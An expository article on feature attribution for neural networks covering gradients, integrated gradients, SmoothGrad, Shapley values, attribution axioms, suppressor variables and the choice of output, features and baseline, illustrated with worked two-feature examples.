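# Feature attribution for neural networks: how the methods assign credit to inputs and what they can prove

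## What a feature attribution is

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, meant to explain one prediction of a model. If a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30%, an attribution might assign +12 percentage points to a short credit history and −5 to a steady income. Researchers have used such scores to interpret models for clinical trials, intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and chemical binding (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*).

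A feature is any unit that gets a score: a column of a table, a pixel, a patch of pixels, or a token (a word or piece of a word). It can differ from the units the model computes with. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) scored whole words and patches of similar pixels, because people can understand a word much more easily than one of the numbers that represent it inside a model.

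Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, formally define attribution using a function F that represents the network, an input x = (x1, …, xn) and a baseline x', which is a reference input for comparison. An attribution of F(x) relative to x' is a vector (a1, …, an) in which ai is the contribution of xi to F(x). Bilodeau and colleagues use a slightly broader definition, in which an attribution method is any function Φ(f, μ, x) that takes a model f, a baseline μ and an input x and returns a score for each feature. Here μ is a probability distribution over inputs, and a single reference input is the case where all the probability is on one point. Some methods don't use μ. Even a function that gave every feature a score of 7 would meet this definition, so whoever designs a method has to explain why its scores are meaningful.

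Attributions in this sense are local, meaning that they concern the one input x. A global explanation describes how features affect the output across a whole population of inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter a lot globally but hardly at all near a given input, or the reverse. Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also distinguishes attribution from explanation in general, which includes rules, similar examples and counterfactuals.

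### The network and its score

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A standard choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network that uses ReLU is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space splits into regions, and inside each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

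The last layer usually has no ReLU, as in the networks that Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020) describe in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*. Its outputs are raw scores, or logits, one per class. A classifier turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Many attribution papers explain the logit of one class and leave the softmax out. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) left it out when generating images that maximise a class's score, because the probability of a class can rise when only the scores of other classes fall. With two classes at logits 2 and 0, for example, the probability of the first is 0.88. Lowering the second logit to −2 raises that probability to 0.98 without changing the first logit. However, *How to Explain Individual Classification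 Decisions* (2009) worked with the probability, and the F of Sundararajan and colleagues takes values between 0 and 1.

The gradient of the score at x contains one slope per feature, which measures how fast the score changes when that feature moves a little and the others stay fixed. Back-propagation, which also computes gradients for training, finds all these slopes in one backward pass through the network. For a ReLU network, the gradient describes the model exactly within the linear region around x but may be badly wrong outside it.

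A baseline is an input that the analyst chooses to stand for absence, such as a black image, and compares with the actual input. Sundararajan and colleagues note that when people hold a cause responsible for an outcome, they compare that outcome, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without the cause. Most networks can't represent a missing pixel, so the analyst needs a baseline to make this comparison. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise analysts to choose one by asking what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they used an image of zeros, since that is the background. For DNA they got sensible results from the background frequencies of the four letters.

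### A two-feature example

A network with one hidden unit is enough to show why dividing credit is hard:

f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

The hidden unit has weights −1 and −1 and bias 1, and the output layer subtracts its value from 1. For non-negative inputs, the network computes min(1, x1 + x2). While x1 + x2 is below 1, the ReLU outputs 1 − x1 − x2, so the network's output equals the sum. Once the sum reaches 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the network's output stays at 1.

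Let the domain be the unit square, so each feature lies between 0 and 1. The input to explain is (1, 0.5) and the baseline is (0, 0). At the input, the hidden sum is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, the ReLU turns it into 0, and f = 1. At the baseline, the hidden sum is 1, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and f = 0. The output rises by 1 from the baseline to the input. How much of that increase should be credited to x1, and how much to x2?

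The network comes from Shrikumar and colleagues, who used it to illustrate saturation, where an output has reached its maximum and no longer changes as its inputs increase. They set both inputs to 1. Setting the second to 0.5 instead makes the two features no longer interchangeable. Sundararajan and colleagues use a similar function of one variable, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2.

Two more values of f show the difficulty, f(1, 0) = 1 and f(0, 0.5) = 0.5. Starting from the baseline, x1 alone raises the output by 1 and x2 alone raises it by 0.5, but together they raise it by only 1. Either feature can therefore supply the same half unit of output. Every value of f is already known, so the analyst has to add a rule to decide which feature should get the credit for that half unit. *Null importance* (2026) makes the same point about feature importance generally, that whether a feature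 counts as uninformative depends on a chosen criterion of relevance.

### Completeness and linearity

Many papers state their rules as axioms, which are properties that the scores must have for every model and input. Two axioms appear throughout the literature, and Bilodeau and colleagues define both in terms of Φ.

An attribution method is complete if the scores always add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline:

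Φ(f, μ, x)1 + … + Φ(f, μ, x)n = f(x) − average of f over μ

With a single baseline input x', the right-hand side is f(x) − f(x'). Shrikumar and colleagues call the property summation-to-delta, and researchers working on Shapley values call it efficiency. It is attractive when people use the output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium, because the scores account for all of it. In the two-feature example, completeness means that the scores sum to 1, so (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and even (3, −2) satisfy it.

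Suppose a model has no interactions between features, so it is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = f1(x1) + … + fn(xn). An attribution method is linear if it gives feature j the score that feature would get if fj were the whole model. Sundararajan and colleagues define linearity more broadly, requiring the attribution of a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. Their definition implies the first one if the method also gives a score of zero to any feature the function does not depend on.

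Together, the two properties determine the scores for every additive model. Linearity reduces the problem to fj alone, and completeness then requires the score of feature j to equal fj(xj) minus the average of fj over the baseline. If the model were x1 + x2, with the same input and baseline as above, every complete and linear method would give x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0.5.

But min(1, x1 + x2) is not additive. In an additive model, moving x1 from 0 to 1 changes the output by the same amount whatever x2 is. Here the change is 1 when x2 = 0 and 0.5 when x2 = 0.5. When features interact like this, methods can satisfy both properties and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Their method, integrated gradients, assigns the whole change of 1 to x1, while Shapley values assign 1/2 to each feature. They call the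 choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

### Four families of methods

Back-propagation methods send a signal from the output back through the layers to the inputs. They developed from the local gradients in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* and from the saliency maps that Simonyan and colleagues computed in 2013, which show the size of the gradient at each pixel. Integrated gradients, published in 2017, is also a back-propagation method, and its formula matches a cost-sharing rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974.

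Local linear fits began with LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. LIME perturbs the input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a small linear model to them, giving more weight to samples closer to the original input.

Reachable-set methods compute a set that contains every output a network can produce from a given set of inputs. They grew out of robustness verification, the attempt to prove that small changes to an input cannot change its predicted class. In 2020, Kopetzki and Günnemann used them to rank features by influence.

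Shapley values come from a 1953 paper on dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) applied the idea to single predictions, using sampling to reduce the computation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought six existing methods into one framework, SHAP.

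### What a guarantee covers

Attribution papers offer guarantees of quite different sorts, and it is easy to take one for another.

An axiom is a guarantee about the scores, such as completeness. A uniqueness theorem shows that only one method satisfies a given list of axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) recount how other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients. They then give four sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods. Even a sound uniqueness theorem takes the baseline as given. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) note in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that the axioms make integrated gradients consistent along the chosen line from baseline to input, but don't establish whether the line or the baseline was a good choice.

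Exact Shapley values require a sum over exponentially many subsets of features, so for neural networks people mostly estimate them. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) instead computes lower and upper bounds, with a proof that the exact value lies between them, and can make the gap as small as desired given enough time. The bounds limit the numerical error, but the meaning of the score still depends entirely on how the analyst defined it.

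A behavioural proof guarantees something about the model itself. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) look for sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if the predicted class stays the same for every input that agrees with x on those features and lies within a stated distance of x. They certify sufficiency with a verifier, a program that proves properties of a network over whole sets of inputs. Reachable sets can support similar proofs. If a set is certain to contain every output the network can produce from a starting set of inputs, and every output in it favours the same class, then no input in the starting set can change the prediction. Refaeli and colleagues describe LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients as largely heuristic by comparison, because these methods' outputs typically rely on local approximations, sampling or particular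 assumptions about perturbations.

An attribution method can satisfy an axiom without proving how the model behaves. Consider three models of a single feature x, given by x, min(1, 2x) and min(4x, 3 − 2x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. All three output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires the feature to get a score of 1 in each. But if x increases slightly above 1, the first model's output rises, the second's stays the same and the third's falls, so the score alone isn't enough to predict which will happen.

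The score can also change when the function near the input does not. Replacing min(1, 2x) with the constant 1, for example, lowers the score from 1 to 0 because it changes the output at the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general version, which holds for any input, any feature and any small interval around that feature's value. It assumes only that the baseline puts some weight outside the interval and that the class of models includes certain piecewise linear functions, as classes of ReLU networks typically do. Then, for any score and any behaviour inside the interval, the class contains a model with both, and every complete and linear method gives the feature that same score. The theorem concerns only what can be inferred from the scores alone, so outside knowledge can make the inference possible again. For example, an analyst who knows that the model is linear can recover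 a feature's exact slope by dividing its score by the difference between its value and its value in a single baseline input.

Shapley values can also conflict with sufficiency. Here, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for Boolean functions of any number of variables, Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, even though they satisfy all of Shapley's axioms.

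## Stating the question the scores must answer

Before running any method, an analyst has to decide which output to explain, what the features are and what a score of zero should mean. Each choice can change the scores even though the model stays the same.

### Which output to explain

A classifier offers several candidates: the logit of one class, its probability, or the difference between the logits of two classes.

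The logit of a single class is ambiguous, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same function to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose a two-class model has logits 2x1 and 0. Adding 5x2 to both gives a second model with logits 2x1 + 5x2 and 5x2. The two models produce identical probabilities, which x2 never affects. Yet the slope of the first logit with respect to x2 is 0 in the first model and 5 in the second. The difference between the logits is 2x1 in both models, so its slopes are the same in both.

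Explaining the probability avoids this problem but makes the features interact. With two classes, the difference between the logits equals the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Raising the log-odds from 0 to 2 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising them from 2 to 4 adds only 0.10. A feature's effect on the probability therefore depends on the other features, even if the log-odds are a sum of separate contributions from each feature. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives that when the log-odds are linear, a feature's Shapley score for the log-odds depends only on that feature's value, but its score for the probability depends on the values of all the features. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), switching from log-odds to probability changed the order of the most important features.

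To explain why a model gave one answer rather than another, we can attribute the difference between the two outputs. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave the language model GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". Explaining "barking" alone usually gives the highest score to the word just before it, which mostly determines the grammar. When they explained the output for "barking" minus the output for "crying", "dog" stood out. When the alternative was "walking", "stop" stood out. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses the same kind of difference to debug language models, comparing a wrong token with a plausible alternative.

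With many classes, the probability already contains a contrast. Write yt for the logit of class t and pt for its probability. Then

gradient of pt = pt(1 − pt) × [gradient of yt − Σ αs × gradient of ys]

where the sum runs over the other classes, and αs is the share of the remaining probability that belongs to class s. Wang and Wang proposed this weighted contrast in 2022, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) reproduced their experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* One test used bird photographs in which the model gave its second choice of species a probability above 10%. They scored image regions with GradCAM, a gradient method that works on a late layer, then kept the regions with positive scores for the second species and blurred the rest. That species' average share of the probability of the top two rose from 0.288 to 0.461 when the scores explained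 its logit, and to 0.759 when they explained its probability.

### What counts as a feature

An explanation method can receive a person's age in years, in bins or as a set of yes/no columns. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept a trained income classifier fixed and changed only the representation of age. For one person, age had the largest SHAP score, at 0.99. After they sorted ages into twelve equal-width bins and replaced each age with the median of its bin, the score fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place. A company could change how a protected attribute is represented to hide its influence.

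Binning the inputs changes the question the scores answer, as well as the scores themselves. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) proves this for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. Putting a binning step in front of a fixed model gives exactly the same scores as explaining the original model at a binned input, compared with binned background data. Patel also measured how much the scores vary when only the random seed changes. Binning changed KernelSHAP's score for age by more than this variation under all six binning schemes tested, but changed LIME's by more than it under only two. The feature rankings barely changed, with a median rank correlation above 0.979, so drops as large as the one above are not inevitable.

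Categorical features need similar care. One-hot encoding replaces a categorical feature with one yes/no column per value, so occupation would have received 15 separate scores in Patel's data. Changing those columns independently also creates records with two occupations or none. Patel kept the columns inside the model and gave the explainers a single occupation feature, while Hwang and colleagues added up the scores of each feature's columns.

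### What a score of zero should mean

People who ask whether a feature matters may mean quite different things. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye separate these meanings by defining what would make a feature irrelevant. Below, Xj is feature j, X−j is all the other features, Y is the real outcome and f is the model.

- Global functional: changing feature j never changes the model's output. For some function g, f(x) = g(x−j) for every input x.
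- Local functional: the same holds for all inputs in some neighbourhood of x.
- Pointwise functional: the slope at x is zero, ∂f(x)/∂xj = 0.
- Marginal statistical: on its own, the feature carries no information about the outcome, I(Xj; Y) = 0. Here I is mutual information, which is zero exactly when two variables are independent.
- Conditional statistical: the feature adds no information once the others are known, I(Xj; Y | X−j) = 0.
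- Predictive risk: the best model in a chosen class does equally well without the feature, R*−j = R*, where R* is the lowest expected loss with all the features and R*−j the lowest without feature j.
- Causal: setting the feature by intervention does not change the distribution of the outcome, P(Y | do(Xj = a)) = P(Y | do(Xj = b)) for all values a and b.

A feature can be locally irrelevant without being globally irrelevant. For the network min(1, x1 + x2) at the input (1, 0.5), the sum is 1.5, so small changes to either feature leave the output at 1, though larger changes can lower it. A feature can also have zero slope without being locally irrelevant. The function x² has zero slope at 0, but any move away from 0 changes the output.

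Duplicated features show how far the other notions can diverge. Let X1 be a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, that causes the outcome Y = X1. Let X2 be a copy of X1 that someone records afterwards, and let the model be f(x1, x2) = x1. X2 is relevant only in the marginal sense, because it predicts Y perfectly. The model ignores it, it adds no information about Y once X1 is known, and changing the record would not change the outcome. X1 is the only feature the model uses, and it causes the outcome, but it is irrelevant in the conditional and predictive-risk senses because X2 could replace it. If the model were (x1 + x2)/2, it would make the same predictions on all real data, but X2 would be functionally relevant.

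*Null importance* also proves when some of these notions coincide:

- Global functional and conditional irrelevance agree, apart from inputs of probability zero, if the outcome is exactly f(X), no feature is determined by the others, and f and the data meet some regularity conditions. The duplicate breaks the second requirement.
- Predictive-risk and conditional irrelevance agree if the model class contains the true distribution of Y given X and the loss rewards only that distribution. To see the first requirement fail, let X1 be uniform between −1 and 1, with X2 = X1² and Y = X1². X2 adds no information to X1, but a linear model needs it: without X2, its lowest squared error rises from 0 to 4/45.
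- Marginal and causal irrelevance agree if the values of the feature are randomly assigned, as in an experiment.
- If a feature is independent of the others, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance. The reverse can fail. If Y is 1 exactly when two independent coin flips differ, neither flip alone says anything about Y, but together they determine it.

Methods differ in which of these notions they address. According to *Null importance*, gradient saliency maps target local functional irrelevance, and integrated gradients target functional irrelevance along the path from the baseline to the input. Both methods give zero to a feature that the model ignores, but a zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature. For saliency maps, the slope may be zero only at x, and for integrated gradients, positive and negative slopes may cancel along the path. The target of Shapley values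 depends on the value function, which can refer to the model, the data, the prediction error or interventions. The paper does not classify LIME, relevance propagation or reachable sets, but these methods also examine the trained model, so they most directly support functional claims.

Some methods outside the four families match a particular notion of irrelevance more closely. Leave-one-covariate-out compares the best achievable loss with and without a feature, so it identifies predictive-risk irrelevance exactly. Knockoffs target conditional irrelevance by comparing each feature with a synthetic stand-in, and they limit the expected share of false discoveries.

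The choice of question can change which features score highly. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest to tell ductal from lobular tumours using 300 molecular features from 461 samples. Integrated gradients gave a high score to the protein beta-catenin, around which the predicted probability changes sharply, but knockoffs did not detect it. By contrast, one microRNA had a high knockoff score even though the average prediction hardly changed with its level. A biologist choosing a molecule for a follow-up experiment would need to know which kind of relevance to look for.

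### Suppressor variables

A good model can use a feature that has no relation to the outcome. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the outcome z is either 1 or −1. The first feature is the outcome plus noise, x1 = z + η, and the second is the noise alone, x2 = η. The model x1 − x2 cancels the noise and recovers z exactly.

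Suppose the noise is also 1 or −1, with equal probability and independently of z. Using x1 alone, the best possible classifier is right 75% of the time, because x1 = 0 leaves it guessing. Using x2 alone, it is right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. With both it is always right. The model is additive, so every complete and linear method gives the same scores relative to the baseline (0, 0), which is also the average input:

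| Outcome z | Noise η | x1 | x2 | Model output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

In the second and third rows, x2 gets all the credit, although it is independent of the outcome. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a model may use age to determine whether a reading is unusual.

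Haufe and colleagues regard a non-zero score for a suppressor as a failure for the usual purposes of attribution. They propose a necessary condition, the statistical association property, which says that a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. If a method lacks this property, a doctor might reject a sound model for using age, or a researcher might announce a link between age and the disease. Testing the scores by deleting features would not expose the problem, because removing the suppressor makes the predictions worse.

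The table shows that no complete and linear method can have this property. Methods that give the suppressor a score of zero use the data as well as the model. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which here is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. But Wilming and colleagues studied only a linear model with a perfectly uninformative suppressor. They acknowledge that it is unclear what score a suppressor should get if it is slightly informative.

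The opposing view is that the score correctly describes the model, whose output does change if x2 changes while x1 stays fixed. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the two should depend on the application. They compared Shapley values that credit only features the model uses with a version that spreads credit among correlated features. For loan applicants, acting on the first kind lowered the predicted risk of default much more than acting on the second. The second kind found more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response.

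Both sides can accept the numbers in the table. The scores support the claim that the model uses x2, but not that x2 is informative about the outcome, and they don't show how the model uses it. As Haufe and colleagues point out, a hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex might be using sex as a predictor, or it might be removing sex-related differences from another feature. Those two cases call for different responses. *Feature salience* (2026) found that image models trained on data where a watermark carried no information about the class performed equally well on images without it. Correcting a model that uses a watermark only to cancel its effect on the image would therefore be unnecessary and could reduce the model's accuracy.

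### From a vague request to a testable question

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to identify what users need to know and state it as a formal problem before designing a method. An analyst can follow the same order with a single request, such as "Did age matter in this loan rejection?"

1. Ask what the person will do with the answer. A compliance officer may want to know whether the same application would have succeeded at another age. A model developer may want to know whether to drop the age column.
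2. Name the output. The officer needs the final decision, while the developer needs the predicted probability of default, to compare with what borrowers actually did.
3. Fix the features. Here age is a whole number of years, and all the columns that encode one category count as a single feature.
4. Write down what "no" would mean. For the officer, it means that the decision is the same at every age from 18 to 80 with the rest of the application unchanged. For the developer, it means R*−age = R* for the class of models the bank is willing to use.
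5. Say what evidence would count against it. One age that reverses the decision is enough for the officer. The developer should look for a loss on new data that rises, after retraining without age, by more than it varies between training runs.
6. Choose a method that tests that statement. The developer can use leave-one-covariate-out. The officer needs no attribution at all, since running the model on the application at each of the 63 ages settles the question.

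## Computing gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient takes the least computation of any attribution, and it describes exactly how the output responds to very small changes in the features. But people often want to explain the larger difference between the model's output for a baseline input and its output for the actual input. Integrated gradients does this by adding up gradients along a path from the baseline to the actual input.

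### The gradient at one input

Back-propagation applies the chain rule from the output back to the inputs. In the two-feature network f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), let h = 1 − x1 − x2 be the hidden sum and r = ReLU(h) the hidden unit's value, so f = 1 − r. A forward pass computes and stores h and r. The backward pass then multiplies the slopes of the three steps:

∂f/∂x1 = ∂f/∂r × ∂r/∂h × ∂h/∂x1 = (−1) × ∂r/∂h × (−1) = ∂r/∂h

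The slope ∂r/∂h is 1 when h is positive and 0 when h is negative. It is undefined when h is exactly 0, where software usually returns 0. The product is the same for x2. At (0.3, 0.2), h is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 1). At (1, 0.5), h is −0.5 and the gradient is (0, 0). In a larger network, the gradient at a unit that feeds several others is the sum of the gradients passed back from them.

If f has a gradient g at x, then for a change d in the input

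f(x + d) = f(x) + g1d1 + … + gndn + error

where the error shrinks faster than d as d approaches zero. This guarantees nothing about a change of any particular size. In a ReLU network, the error is exactly zero until a hidden unit switches on or off. Starting from (1, 0.5), x1 can fall all the way to 0.5 before that happens, but the gradient alone doesn't reveal this distance.

The example also shows saturation. The gradient at (1, 0.5) is (0, 0), although f rose from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Both zeros are correct for small changes, but they don't show how to divide the increase between the features. Sundararajan and colleagues addressed this problem with an axiom, sensitivity(a): if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Large networks saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*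 (2020) plots the output of an image classifier, Inception V4, as a baseline image gradually turns into a photograph. The score for the correct class rises early and then hardly changes.

### Gradient times input and SmoothGrad

In a linear model w1x1 + … + wnxn, feature i contributes wixi to the output. Gradient times input replaces the weight wi with the slope of the output with respect to xi. At (0.3, 0.2), it gives 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to f. At (1, 0.5), it gives 0 for both features, so it doesn't solve the saturation problem.

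Multiplying by the input also makes image maps look sharper, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues warn in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. An edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. If black is coded as 0, black pixels always score zero, so the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

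Their own method deals with a different problem, which is that gradient maps of images are usually speckled. They moved an image along a segment so short that a person couldn't tell its two ends apart, and the slopes for a single pixel still changed sharply along the way. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ ∇f(x + εk)

Here ∇f is the gradient and each εk is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values generally worked well, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. As n grows, the average approaches the gradient of a blurred version of f.

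At (1, 0.5), noise with σ = 0.2 switches the hidden unit on in about 4% of samples, so SmoothGrad gives each feature about 0.04. With σ = 0.1, each gets about 0.0002. Saturation remains a problem unless the noise is large enough to reach the sloping part of the function. But large noise also produces inputs outside the valid range. Here x1 is at its maximum, so half the samples exceed it. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such samples cause part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps.

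Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth to compare them with. They accept that the speckle might accurately show that the network relies on scattered pixels. A smoother map would then be easier to read but less accurate.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline x' to the input x. A point on this line is γ(t) = x' + t(x − x'), with t running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

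d/dt f(γ(t)) = Σ (xi − x'i) × ∂f/∂xi(γ(t))

Now integrate both sides from t = 0 to t = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes f(x) − f(x'). The right side splits into one term per feature, and that term is the feature's score:

IGi(x) = (xi − x'i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi(x' + t(x − x')) dt

This also proves completeness, because the terms add up to f(x) − f(x').

In the running example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) is (t, 0.5t), and its coordinates sum to 1.5t. Both slopes are 1 until this sum reaches 1, at t = 2/3, and 0 afterwards, so each integral is 2/3. The score of x1 is 1 × 2/3 = 2/3, and the score of x2 is 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3. The two scores add up to 1, which is the whole increase in the output.

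Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that f is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough to prove completeness. Cantor's staircase function rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness when f is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and differentiable at almost every point of the path.

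ReLU networks always meet the first condition but can fail the second. For example, max(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1) fails it because the whole path runs along the line x1 = x2, where the function has no gradient. Software still returns scores, but they depend on how the network computes the maximum. If the software treats the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0, computing the maximum as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 gives scores of 0 and 1, while computing it as ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 gives 1 and 0.

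Near the crease, the scores exist but are unstable. For the same function, x1 gets all the credit at the input (1, 0.99), and x2 gets it all at (0.99, 1). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that the scores can be this sensitive in ReLU networks. It also proves that this can't happen if the gradient is Lipschitz continuous, and bounds how fast the scores can change in that case.

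### Computing the integral

In practice, the analyst replaces the integral with an average over m points on the line:

IGi(x) ≈ (xi − x'i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂f/∂xi(x' + (k/m)(x − x')), for k = 1 to m

| Steps m | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum | Gap to f(x) − f(x') |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Exact | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

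With a single step, the average contains only the gradient at the input, so the result with a zero baseline is gradient times input.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly f(x) − f(x') and using more steps if they don't. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 steps and suggests judging the gap between the two values relative to the size of the output.

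A large gap proves that the integration is inaccurate, but an inaccurate integration can also produce a small gap, because errors in different scores can cancel. For example, for the function min(1, 2x1) − min(1, 2x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the exact scores are 1 and −1. Integrating with one step gives 0 for both, yet the gap is zero. It is therefore worth doubling m as well, to see whether the individual scores change.

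Adding more steps does not fix another problem, which comes from the flat part of the path. The output does not change there, so the products of slope and distance must sum to zero across the inputs, but individual products can be large and still enter the scores. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) computed separate maps for the rising and flat parts of the path. The map from the flat part was noisier, and the full map was more similar to it than to the map from the rising part.

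One remedy is to weight each step by how much the output changes. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) writes a family of methods in this form:

score of feature i = Σ wi × (change in f over the step)

The weights wi depend on the gradient at each step, are never negative and add up to 1 across the features. Steps where f barely changes therefore add almost nothing to the scores. The scores sum to f(x) − f(x') for any number of steps, so the completeness check can't be used to test their accuracy.

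Methods in this family can also violate linearity. One of them, Important Direction Gradient Integration, makes the weights proportional to the squared slopes. For the model x1 − x2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.5), the output rises by 0.5 and the squared slopes are equal, so each feature scores 0.25. The score for x2 is positive even though x2 lowers the output. Every complete and linear method gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of −0.5.

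### Why a straight line?

Any path γ from the baseline to the input gives a set of scores, computed by replacing xi − x'i with the rate of change of feature i along the path, inside the integral. In the running example, if neither feature decreases along the path, both slopes are 1 until the path crosses the line x1 + x2 = 1 and 0 afterwards, so the scores are the coordinates of the crossing point. Raising x1 first gives (1, 0), raising x2 first gives (0.5, 0.5), and the straight line gives (2/3, 1/3).

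Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line in two steps. First, they claimed that path methods are the only ones to satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness.
- Linearity, in their broader sense.
- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on scores zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. Relevance propagation, the subject of the next section, can break this one.

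Second, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Under this axiom, if swapping two features never changes f, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal scores. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that averages over several paths, including Shapley values, can also satisfy all the axioms.

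Both steps have gaps. The first relies on a theorem from economics, which Friedman proved in 2004 for dividing the cost of a project. In that setting, costs never fall when demand rises, and nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for neural networks. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the claim fails there if "path methods" are limited to paths that never double back, as in Friedman's theorem, because paths that do double back satisfy the same four axioms. In the running example, a path can go once round the unit square, through (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0) back to (0, 0), and then reach the input through (0, 1) and (1, 1). This path gives x1 a score of −1 and x2 a score of 2, although raising x1 never lowers f.

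They repair this by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction. For ReLU networks, this result also requires that the paths not run along creases, where the gradient is undefined.

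The second step has a gap because symmetry restricts the path only when the two features have matching values. At (1, 0.5) they don't match, so the path can curve. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight when the values match and curved otherwise. In the running example, it gives attributions of about 0.683 and 0.317.

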